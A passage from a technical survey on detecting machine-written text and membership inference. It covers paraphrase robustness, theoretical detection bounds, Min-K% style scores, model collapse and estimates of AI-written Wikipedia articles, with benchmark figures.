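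The method needs no estimate of how people write, but only the provider can run it. Someone who doesn't know the source model would have to ask every company that might have produced the text. No company stores the text that a model generates on a private computer. If a search finds no match, it could therefore be because a person wrote the passage, another company's model generated it, or the rewording changed it too much.

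Storage and search costs grow with use, and the company has to keep text that its customers may consider private. The search service could also reveal whether someone has used the model to write about a particular subject.

A larger store of texts produces more false matches. Suppose each unrelated text has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a given human essay closely enough to count. With a million stored texts, the chance of at least one false match is 0.1%, but with a billion it is 63%. A stricter matching rule would lower these chances but miss more paraphrases.

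A genuine match can mislead too. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to polish it, the company stores the polished version, and the student's original draft will then match it. Storing prompts along with outputs would help the company distinguish such a draft from an essay the chatbot wrote.

### Draft origin and final wording in HART

The HART benchmark, which appeared earlier as a test on unedited text, also contains edited text. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, built it from student essays, paper introductions, stories and news articles. It has equal numbers of four kinds of text:

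- human text that nobody has edited;
- human drafts that a model has polished or reorganised;
- direct model output, which a model wrote from a title or prompt;
- AI drafts that a model, a commercial tool or a person has reworded to sound more human.

The same texts can test a detector on different questions, including draft origin (whether a person or a model wrote the first version) and whether the final wording is human or machine-like. For the second question, the polished human drafts count as machine wording and the reworded AI drafts as human wording.

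Tang and colleagues used one set of scores to answer both questions. The table shows AUROC for their method, CPD, and three other detectors. CPD compares each token's gain from earlier context with the gain expected under the scoring model. In the first five rows, a high AUROC means texts with AI drafts score as more machine-like.

| Comparison | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | NTS | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
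| Unedited human text and direct AI output | 0.758 | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| Polished human drafts and direct AI output | 0.734 | 0.838 | 0.874 | 0.908 |
| Unedited human text and reworded AI drafts | 0.346 | 0.619 | 0.770 | 0.908 |
| Polished human drafts and reworded AI drafts | 0.247 | 0.453 | 0.613 | 0.767 |
| All texts, by draft origin | 0.521 | 0.704 | 0.797 | 0.892 |
| All texts, by final wording | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.701 | 0.655 |

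CPD has the highest AUROC of these detectors for draft origin and the lowest for final wording. Log-likelihood is close to chance for draft origin but fairly good for final wording.

Most of the difference comes from the fourth row, which compares a polished human draft with a reworded AI draft. For this pair, judging by final wording gives the opposite answer to judging by draft origin. Log-likelihood ranks the polished human draft as more machine-like about 75% of the time, which is right for final wording and wrong for draft origin. CPD usually ranks the reworded AI draft as more machine-like, so it scores 0.767 for draft origin and 0.233 for final wording.

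The groups are of equal size, so each overall AUROC is the average of four pairwise comparisons. The effect of editing on CPD can therefore be calculated for drafts of the same origin. On average, CPD ranks direct AI output above reworded AI drafts, and polished human drafts above unedited human text, about 70% of the time, compared with 73% for log-likelihood. So editing changes CPD's scores, but usually not enough to reverse the order of human and AI drafts.

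The label "human wording" also covers many texts that contain no human wording, because models and tools did much of the rewording in HART. A detector that correctly recognised a second model's choices in these texts would score lower for it. The 0.655 therefore measures how well the detector identifies wording that the benchmark counts as human, which a person didn't always choose.

Tang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the CPD score separately. On unedited human text and reworded AI drafts, the part that resembles Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.554, the part that corrects for common tokens had 0.828, and the two together had 0.909. Rewording AI text to sound human probably replaces common words with rarer ones. That makes the text less predictable, but it also leaves more rare words than the scoring model predicts, which the second part of the score measures.

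### Who did the rewording

Tang and colleagues compared unedited human text with reworded AI drafts of 300 to 500 tokens, again at a 5% false-positive rate. CPD caught 87% of the drafts reworded by models, 69% of those reworded by people and 46% of those reworded by a commercial tool. Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of the drafts reworded by people.

Bao and colleagues likewise found that human editing changed their scores less than automatic rewording did. They suggest that the human editing, unlike the automatic rewording, wasn't meant to avoid detection. An ordinary writer who tidies up a chatbot's answer may be closer to these editors than to the tools.

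Allowing AI polishing also makes detection harder. At a 5% false-positive rate, CPD catches 74% of the reworded AI drafts when the human texts in the comparison are unedited. If models have polished the human texts, the threshold has to be higher to keep the same false-positive rate, and CPD catches only 45% of the same AI drafts.

### Scoring content separately from wording

Perplexity can't distinguish a surprising idea from a surprising way of expressing an ordinary one. Bao and colleagues therefore score each text's content and wording separately. They score content by asking GPT-4o to restate the text in simple language and running Fast-DetectGPT on the restatement, and they score wording by running the same detector on the original. A small classifier trained on labelled examples combines the two scores.

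GPT-4o restates every text in its own words, so any remaining difference between human and AI drafts should come mainly from their content. However, GPT-4o may keep some of the original phrasing.

On HART, the second score raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for draft origin from 0.711 to 0.855, and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 47% to 59%. Tang and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures for Fast-DetectGPT alone, so the two studies are roughly comparable. CPD did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.892 and recall of 62%, and it needs neither GPT-4o nor labelled examples.

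The content score may be less useful when a person supplies the ideas. HART's AI drafts started from little more than a title or a prompt, so the models had to invent most of the content. Someone who gives a chatbot detailed notes gets a draft with human content and machine wording. HART doesn't test this case, so its results for draft origin may not apply.

### Increasing amounts of AI editing

HART gives each edited text one label, no matter how much the editor changed. Tang and colleagues also studied 936 human drafts from the GEN benchmark after light, medium and heavy editing by three large open models. They compared every version with the same 936 direct AI outputs.

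CPD's AUROC fell from 0.935 for the original human drafts to 0.777 after the heaviest editing, which changed 60% to 80% of the text. Its recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 79% to 52%. At that level of editing, the other seven detectors all had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank the edited human drafts as more machine-like than text that came entirely from a model.

In another test, on DetectRL-X, models rewrote 6,000 AI drafts in three ways. The human texts were not edited, and the false-positive rate was again 5%.

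| Version of the AI draft | CPD's recall |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.6% |
| Expanded | 99.9% |
| Condensed | 53.6% |
| Polished | 44.9% |
| All three kinds of rewriting together | 65.6% |

The combined figure shows almost no effect from rewriting because a large gain offsets two losses. Expansion adds machine-written text and makes the passage longer, and CPD's score grows with length. The result for polishing is more surprising, because recall fell by about 21 percentage points even though models wrote both the draft and the changes. The number of models involved is therefore a poor predictor of how easy a text is to detect.

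### Texts with a recorded history

Most benchmarks create mixed text automatically, for example by having a model polish a finished human article in one step. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, instead recorded people as they wrote with a model. Their 99 participants wrote in an editor where they could type, ask a model to continue the text, or ask it to revise a passage. The editor logged every prompt and change, so the team knew where each token came from.

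The resulting dataset, AITDNA, has 362 texts, 95 of which participants wrote without a model. On average, models supplied 51% of the tokens in a text, and the text switched between human and AI tokens 23 times. Most detectors instead assume that a text has a single author, either human or AI.

Dycke and colleagues first counted a text as AI-generated if at least half its tokens came from a model. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, did well, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 and false-positive rates of 12% and 16%. The eight open detectors had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.79, while flagging every text would give 0.74. Seven of them had false-positive rates of about 96% or more, so they flagged nearly everything.

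Badly placed thresholds explain part of this failure. Log-rank's scores were informative, with an AUROC of 0.825, even though its decisions were not. Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.625, but Dycke and colleagues ran it with Gemma-3-1B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, instead of its usual Falcon pair. In other tests, similar detectors performed worse when they used instruction-tuned models for scoring.

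The results also depended on the share of AI tokens at which a text counts as AI-generated. When Dycke and colleagues varied this cut-off between 10% and 50%, the F1 of a plain likelihood detector changed by 0.07 on AITDNA and by up to 0.8 on another dataset. Two older datasets of polished human writing label every polished text as AI-generated, including some in which Dycke and colleagues found no AI tokens.

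Many universities and publishers care less about how many tokens a model generated than about what the writer asked it to do. Dycke and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that allows language polishing but prohibits other AI-written sentences. GPTZero's F1 fell from 0.87 for finding all AI sentences to 0.26 for finding prohibited ones, and Pangram's fell from 0.85 to 0.25. Fewer sentences break the narrower rule, which in itself lowers F1, but the main difficulty is that a finished sentence doesn't show what the writer asked the model to do. A log of the writing process records those requests, so it is better evidence for enforcing this kind of rule.

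### The total-variation bound

Better detectors might overcome some of these problems, but the overlap between human and machine text limits every detector. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues derived an AUROC limit of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, as Ghosal and colleagues describe in their survey. The limit follows because the probability of any event can differ between the two kinds of text by at most TV.

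One such event is that a detector's score is above its threshold. Its probability is the recall for machine text and the false-positive rate for human text. The two can differ by at most TV, so

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

Recall also can't exceed one, so the largest possible area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate is

(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

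At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, where the AUROC limit is 0.68, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can catch at most 25% of machine texts. Even the best detector may fall short of these limits. Reaching the AUROC limit would require some texts that only a model could write and others that only a person could write.

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that reliable detection becomes impossible as models approach human writing. The formula supports this if TV becomes small, but it doesn't show that TV is small for any real model. Mitchell and colleagues note that DetectGPT still worked on the largest models they could test, so TV may not shrink steadily as models become more capable. They add that training on human feedback may further weaken the link between capability and TV, because such training does not aim only to imitate human text.

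Benchmark results also give a rough lower limit on TV, since TV is at least the gap between recall and the false-positive rate. At a 5% false-positive rate on HART, CPD's recall is 93% for unedited text, which implies a TV of at least about 0.88, and 45% for polished human drafts and reworded AI drafts, which implies at least 0.40. These estimates apply only to HART's mix of texts and models. The second is so much lower partly because CPD isn't the ideal detector, so the true TV could be higher.

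The bound also does not imply that every paraphrase makes detection harder, because rewording only the machine texts can make them either more or less like human writing. On DetectRL-X, expanding the AI drafts made them much easier to separate from human text.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound covers only one text at a time. If a detector has n independent texts from the same source, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections:

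TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n)).

I is the Chernoff information, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. As n increases, the distance approaches one, and so does the limit on AUROC.

Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, and its flags are the only evidence. The total variation distance is then 0.2, and AUROC for one text is 0.60. Counting the flags in 25 texts from the same source raises AUROC to about 0.93, and counting them in 100 texts raises it to 0.998.

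Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the number of texts needed for an AUROC of ε as proportional to

(1/TV²) · log[1/(1 − ε)].

For an AUROC of 0.95, this expression is 75 at a TV distance of 0.2 and 300 at 0.1, so halving the distance quadruples the number of texts. These figures are for a hard case in which every text gives a little evidence. If a model occasionally produced a phrase that no person would write, far fewer texts might be enough.

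Their experiments support the general trend. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 with longer passages. An automatic paraphraser lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect.

Another experiment gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent text of equal quality would raise AUROC only to about 0.81. Chakraborty and colleagues built their training pairs by recombining texts, and the result would be too optimistic if some of those texts also appeared in the test pairs.

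The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but they are rarely fully independent. Posts from one account may share a subject, a prompt or a template, so each new post adds less evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second formula, which requires more texts when they are related. For a TV of 0.2 and a target AUROC of 0.95, the expression rises from 75 to about 430 when the posts form ten groups of ten with a dependence of 0.5 on a scale from zero to one.

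A person's writing habits cause a more serious problem. The theory treats each human text as an independent sample of human writing in general, but all the posts on a personal account come from one person. Suppose the weak detector flags 60% of that person's posts because their style is predictable. A rule that flags an account if more than half its posts look machine-written would then flag this person about 97% of the time after 100 posts, compared with about 2% for an average writer. More posts would make the mistake more likely. A monitor would need earlier writing by the same person, or by people with a similar style, to set a fair threshold.

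A monitor is most likely to have enough samples when it is judging a source rather than a single document. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media platform, which can collect many posts from an account to decide whether it is a bot. An investigator studying a network of suspect websites can likewise combine thousands of articles, as Icard and colleagues did with Storm-1516. The posts or articles should cover different subjects, and there should be reason to think most were produced in the same way.

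A teacher with one essay or an editor with one submission has no such collection. Splitting the text into sentences doesn't create one, because the sentences share an author, a subject and often a prompt. Even a year's essays from one student may not be enough. If the student used a chatbot for three essays out of ten, the theory doesn't apply, because it assumes that the whole collection comes from either a human or a machine. The teacher also couldn't tell from the average score which three essays involved the chatbot.

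## Detecting training data with the same statistics

Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to its training texts. A text with high probability may therefore be the model's own output or a human text from its training data. Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi, Ajith and colleagues study a version of the task in which the tester can compute token probabilities but knows nothing about the training data. Authors might use such a test to check whether a developer trained a model on their books.

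Researchers can also use these statistics to check whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data. If the answers leaked too, the model may repeat them from memory, and its score will overstate its ability. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers usually can't search it. They can instead test whether the model predicts the benchmark's questions better than similar questions it can't have been trained on. In controlled tests, Shi and colleagues found leaked examples harder to detect when the training set was larger, the learning rate was lower or the example appeared fewer times. A leaked question that appeared on only one web page is therefore hard to detect.

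### Min-K% and Min-K%++

The simplest membership score is log-likelihood, which has a familiar weakness: some texts are easy to predict whether or not they are members. Shi and colleagues' score, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens. They expect an unfamiliar text to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and a training text to contain fewer of them. The score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

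where the sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. A k of 20 worked best on their validation data.

Two ten-token texts can have the same average log-likelihood of −2 but different Min-K% scores. If eight tokens in the first text have a log-probability of −1 and two have −6, its Min-K% is −6. If eight tokens in the second have a log-probability of −1.5 and two have −4, its Min-K% is −4, so the second text looks more like training data.

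Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles about events. The non-members are 394 articles created after the start of 2023, too late to be in the tested models' training data. The members are 394 older articles that the training data probably contained. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for log-likelihood. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase the articles, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.71. If Min-K% mainly measured memorised wording, paraphrasing should have lowered the AUROC more. The newer articles may instead be harder to predict because they contain unfamiliar names and dates.

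The same doubt applies to their test of GPT-3 on copyrighted books. They chose a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT had memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, and Min-K% separated excerpts from the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. At that threshold, it flagged more than half the excerpts in nearly 90 of 100 older books. It could have flagged some of those excerpts because the book was old or famous, rather than because GPT-3 was trained on it.

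Min-K%++ adjusts each token's log-probability for what the model expected at that position. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the token score as

z(xᵢ) = [log p(xᵢ) − μᵢ] / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's own predictions. After "She made a cup of", "tea" scores +0.6 and "soup" scores −5.4. Min-K%++ averages the scores of the lowest k% of tokens.

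Min-K%++ is almost the same as single-model Fast-DetectGPT, which sums the differences log p(xᵢ) − μᵢ over every token and divides once, by the standard deviation of the sum. If k is 100 and σᵢ is the same at every position, Min-K%++ equals the Fast-DetectGPT score divided by the square root of the number of tokens, so the two rank texts of equal length identically. The main remaining difference is that Min-K%++ concentrates on the most surprising tokens. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier membership test, the neighbourhood attack, is identical to DetectGPT.

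### One optimal score for two tasks

The theorem of Koike and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their 2025 paper, gives a theoretical reason for the resemblance: the likelihood ratio that is ideal for machine-text detection is also the best score for membership. The membership half needs a longer argument, because members and non-members both come from human writing. The two hypotheses concern the model's training set, and the proof has five steps:

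1. Under one hypothesis, the training set consists of N random human texts. Under the other, it consists of x and N − 1 random human texts. The best test compares the probability of getting this particular model under each hypothesis.
2. Assume that the model gives every text a probability equal to its share of the training set. A text that appears three times has a probability of 3/N.
3. The only useful evidence is then K, the number of times x appears. Random human texts fill the remaining places in the same way under both hypotheses.
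4. Let q be the probability of x under human writing. If the training set is entirely random, K has a binomial distribution with N draws and probability q. If it includes x deliberately, K is one plus a binomial count from N − 1 draws.
5. Dividing the second probability of K = k by the first leaves k/(Nq). Since k/N is the model's probability for x, this is P_model(x)/P_human(x).

The assumption in step 2 is very strong. A model that reproduced training frequencies exactly would give a probability of zero to every text outside its training set, so checking for a nonzero probability would identify members with certainty. It could generate only exact copies of its training texts, so all its output would also be members. The assumption itself therefore removes most of the difference between the two tasks.

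The theorem also limits the improvement over random guessing to √(KL(P_human‖P_model)/8). Under the same assumption this limit is useless, because the KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text a person might write. The derivation uses the distance between human and model text, which is the right distance for machine-text detection, but membership inference depends on how much models trained with the text differ from models trained without it.

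### What changes after a single pass

Developers usually train large models on most of their data only about once. These models generalise, giving reasonable probabilities to texts outside the training set, and adding one text to the training set changes them only slightly. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that, for such models, other membership scores may work better than one based on P_model(x).

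Log-likelihood can be weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Suppose training on a text once raises its average log-likelihood by 0.02 per token, while texts differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the scores are normally distributed, log-likelihood distinguishes training texts from other texts with an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

LiRA, a method from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, removes most of the variation in difficulty by comparing one text's scores across many models. It trains reference models with and without the text, fits a normal distribution to each group's scores, and compares how likely the target model's score is under each distribution. If the text's log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.04 within each group, the same increase of 0.02 gives an AUROC of 0.64.

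Training that many reference models takes a lot of compute. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied LiRA to GPT-2-style models with up to a billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The method worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, so even a much stronger test than Min-K% gives only moderate evidence of whether a particular text was in the training data.

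### Similar rankings, very different accuracy

Koike and colleagues also compared the two tasks experimentally. They tested seven membership methods, five machine-text detectors and four simple baselines, such as log-likelihood and entropy.

The membership experiments used five sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and five kinds of text from MIMIR. MIMIR takes its members from the training portion of the Pile and its non-members from the test portion, so the two groups differ much less than in WikiMIA. The experiments on machine-text detection used eight kinds of writing from RAID by five generators. Three of these were open models (GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat and Llama-2-70B-Chat), which also did the scoring. Text from the other two, ChatGPT and GPT-4, was scored with substitute models.

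Methods that ranked high on membership inference also tended to rank high on detecting text from the three open models. The rank correlation was 0.66 across 15 methods and 0.78 among the ten best at membership inference. Binoculars, a machine-text detector, had the highest average AUROC on both tasks. The next table gives AUROCs for some of the conditions, with Pythia-12B as the target model for membership inference.

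| Score | Members: Wikipedia | Members: web pages | Members: PubMed Central | GPT-2 XL news | MPT-30B-Chat news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.540 | 0.946 | 0.999 |
| Zlib | 0.567 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.804 |
| Min-K% | 0.578 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.552 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.629 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
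| Binoculars | 0.606 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Most of these scores detect machine-written news almost perfectly but identify training data only slightly better than chance. With the smallest Pythia model, all six had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52 on the same three kinds of member text. A rank correlation compares only the order of the methods, so it can be high even when the best method on one task is nearly useless. Koike and colleagues also caution that their theorem does not directly imply the correlation. The theorem concerns the best possible score and doesn't determine how imperfect scores should rank.

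Other studies found similarly low accuracy on MIMIR. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that most methods performed close to random on Pythia. It attributed this to huge training sets, roughly one pass of training over them, and overlap between members and non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reported AUROCs for Min-K%++ within about half a percentage point of those in the Pythia-12B columns above.

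Code from GitHub looks like an exception. Koike and colleagues left it out of the ranking, but log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.836 on it with Pythia-12B. Memorisation probably isn't the main reason, because the smallest model already reached 0.763. MIMIR filters out non-members that share long strings with the training data. Since programmers reuse so much code, the remaining non-members may be mostly unusual files, which would be harder to predict whether or not the model had trained on them.

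Transfer between the tasks is also limited on text from closed models. Min-K% did about as well as some strong detectors on average, but Binoculars did much better. On paper abstracts written by GPT-4 and scored with a small Llama model, Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.56 and Binoculars had 0.97.

### Testing a whole benchmark

Weak evidence from individual texts can add up, as it does across many posts from one account. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents, and they combine paragraph scores to judge documents and collections. If scores are normally distributed and have an AUROC of 0.55 on one text, their average over 100 independent texts has an AUROC of about 0.90.

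Averaging suits leaked benchmarks, because a single file in the training data may contain hundreds of questions. But it also magnifies any other difference between the benchmark and the comparison questions, such as their age, subject or style. The fairest comparison would be with unpublished questions that the same people wrote at the same time. Training data may also contain a paraphrase of a question, or the article it was based on, but not the question itself. A test for exact membership could then correctly find that the question was absent, even though the model had learned the answer.

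### Why zlib transfers poorly

The zlib score divides a text's surprise by its size after compression with zlib, a standard program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings and giving common symbols shorter codes. The compressed size is a rough estimate of how hard the text is to predict regardless of the model. The score ranked 10th of 15 methods at detecting training data but 14th at detecting machine-generated text.

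Koike and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of text in each comparison. Members and non-members are both human writing and compress about equally well, so dividing by compressed size preserves the small difference in surprise. Machine text is usually easier to compress than human text, so the same division can hide its lower surprise. For example, a human text outside the training data with a surprise of 600 and a compressed size of 400 would score 1.5, and so would a machine text with a surprise of 450 and a compressed size of 300. A human text from the training data with a surprise of 580 and a compressed size of 400 would score 1.45, so the score would still distinguish it from the non-member.

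### Machine-written or memorised?

A low score can't show whether a model wrote a text or memorised it. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous human-written texts. It misclassified three as machine-written because they scored below its threshold of 0.901. The table lists those three and three others, along with the GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara. Expected surprise is the denominator of the Binoculars score.

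| Text | Surprise per token | Expected surprise | Binoculars score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's capybara paragraph | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Snippet from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 |
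| "To Fall in Love with You", an unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

The Constitution and the capybara paragraph have nearly the same Binoculars score for opposite reasons. Raw surprise is lower for the Constitution, but low surprise isn't a reliable sign of memorisation either, since repetitive machine text can also be very predictable. Famous texts don't always score low. "Blowin' in the Wind" is almost as predictable as the speech, but its expected surprise is also low, so Binoculars correctly classifies it as human-written. The *Cosmos* snippet isn't especially predictable, so its low score may have little to do with memorisation.

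Whether these errors matter depends on how the detector is used. Hans and colleagues note that flagging memorised text may help a plagiarism checker, but someone removing machine-written text from a training corpus would lose human writing.

Membership tests make the opposite mistake, taking machine-written text for training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested whether several scores could identify Wikipedia passages from the training data of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They first compared the passages with human-written non-members, then replaced the non-members with machine-written continuations of the same texts. The next table shows AUROC, and a value below 0.5 means the non-members looked more like training data than the members did. The reference score compares GPT-Neo's loss with another model's.

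| Who wrote the non-members | Log-likelihood | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.238 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

When the non-members were GPT-Neo's own output, Min-K%++ ranked the machine text as more likely to be training data than the real training text in about 98% of pairs. It also misranked text from other models. Whether a model had generated a text evidently affected how surprising it was much more than whether the text was in the training data.

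The zlib score had an AUROC of 0.958 when distinguishing members from Llama 2's text and only 0.623 when distinguishing the same members from human text. Memorisation can't account for the increase, so the score must also depend on some property of the generated text, perhaps its length or repetitiveness. Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that zlib may be more robust, but this dependence is another likely explanation for its figures.

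These results matter for anyone checking a benchmark for leaks. If a model wrote the comparison questions, they may look more familiar than leaked human questions and hide the leak. If a model wrote the benchmark and people wrote the comparison questions, the benchmark could appear to have leaked when it hadn't.

### A method for both tasks

A method that learns from labelled examples might use different evidence for each task. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, score each token many times, with progressively less of the preceding text:

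ℓ(s, t) = log p(xₜ | xₛ, …, xₜ₋₁),

where s is the position at which the context starts. A text with T tokens gives T(T − 1)/2 such values. They add further measures, including how much the context raises a token's probability and how far its log-probability is from the expected value. A logistic regression then learns how to weigh these measures by context length and position in the text. A second version also uses products of measures for the same token, including measures from different context lengths.

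They fitted the method separately for each task and tested each version with five scoring models. On text by GPT-4o, the version for machine-text detection had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.996, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for Fast-DetectGPT. On WikiMIA, the version for membership detection scored between 0.953 and 0.983, compared with 0.765 to 0.871 for the best earlier method. The products improved membership detection but made little difference to machine-text detection, so training data and machine-generated text seem to produce somewhat different patterns in the probabilities.

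The membership results are probably too optimistic. WikiMIA's labels depend on when an article was created, so a trained classifier can learn to recognise newer subjects. The benchmark also contains the same articles cut to 32, 64, 128 and 256 words. Sun and Cai describe balancing their training and test sets by label and length, but not keeping all versions of an article in the same set. If they didn't, the classifier could have been trained on one version of an article and tested on another. With only 100 training texts, which would make such overlap rarer, the median AUROC on WikiMIA was 0.714. But more training data would improve the results even without overlap, so this doesn't prove that overlap raised the main results.

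The method also doesn't distinguish whether a single predictable text is memorised human text or machine text. Each classifier has only two labels, and neither test includes both kinds of text. Testing this distinction would need at least three groups: human text from the training data, human text from outside it, and machine-written text from outside it.

Comparing several models can sometimes help. A human text that was in only one model's training data should be unusually predictable to that model alone, while machine text is often predictable to many models. The reference scores in Naseh and Mireshghallah's test partly support this. They still ranked training texts above text by GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models more often than not, but failed on GPT-Neo's own output. The comparison won't help with the US Constitution, which is probably in every large model's training data, but its date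 shows that no language model wrote it.

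## Estimating and filtering machine-written text in training corpora

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and earlier models write a growing share of it. Before deciding whether to remove any machine-written text, developers need to know how much there is. A detector that often misjudges individual documents can still give a good estimate of the machine-written share of a million documents, if developers know how often it errs.

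### Model collapse

The main worry is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on data that earlier generations have polluted. Rare kinds of text disappear first. Later, the models' output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

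Chance alone can start the process. Suppose one text in a thousand uses a particular idiom, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If the next training set consists of 1,000 texts sampled from that model, the probability that none contains the idiom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on those texts can't learn the idiom, and neither can its successors. Common expressions are almost never lost this way.

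Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on the small language model OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

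The second result is closer to real practice, because developers keep their old data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions of it. Many of the most alarming results assume that each generation's data replaces everything before it. If synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, the models' average error on real data doesn't grow without limit. In a simple model of resampling, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. For web-scale data, that is trillions of generations. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare data to disappear, though they don't know how much, and the idiom example shows that this loss can happen long before total collapse.

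Theoretical work since then gives no general guarantee. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the human share shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for studying single sequences of models rather than averages over many, since developers train only one, and describes an experiment in which diversity eventually vanishes with probability one.

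Synthetic text therefore seems unlikely to make future models useless, but it could crowd out rare human writing. A filter might prevent that loss or add to it, depending on which texts it removes.

### New Wikipedia articles

Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, and its articles have known creation dates. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) compared articles created in August 2024 in four languages with articles from before March 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out. They ran GPTZero and Binoculars on both sets, and aimed to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of the older articles. They treated these flags as false positives because few people were writing with language models when those articles were created.

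GPTZero flagged 156 of the 2,909 new English articles, or 5.36%, and Binoculars flagged 96, or 3.3%. Brooks and colleagues subtracted the 1% false-positive rate from GPTZero's figure and estimated that at least 4.36% of the new articles contained significant machine-written text. The thresholds may have been slightly too loose, because one tool flagged 39 of the 2,965 older English articles, or 1.3%, and the other flagged 31. If GPTZero was the one that flagged 39, the estimate falls to about 4.0%.

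The next table shows the share of new articles that at least one of the two tools flagged. If each tool has a false-positive rate of 1%, together they wrongly flag at most 2% of articles, so the last column shows the share minus 2 percentage points.

| Language | New articles | Flagged by either tool | Share flagged | Minus 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,909 | 207 | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Italian | 3,003 | 206 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
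| German | 3,907 | 249 | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| French | 3,138 | 174 | 5.5% | 3.5% |

These figures don't reliably rank the languages. Both detectors probably miss more machine text outside English. In Italian, one contributor wrote 57 of the flagged articles, more than a quarter of the total, and had noted that they were translations from French Wikipedia.

To see why subtraction gives a lower bound, let π be the true share of machine-written articles, R the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. The share it flags is

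F = πR + (1 − π)f, so F − f = π(R − f).

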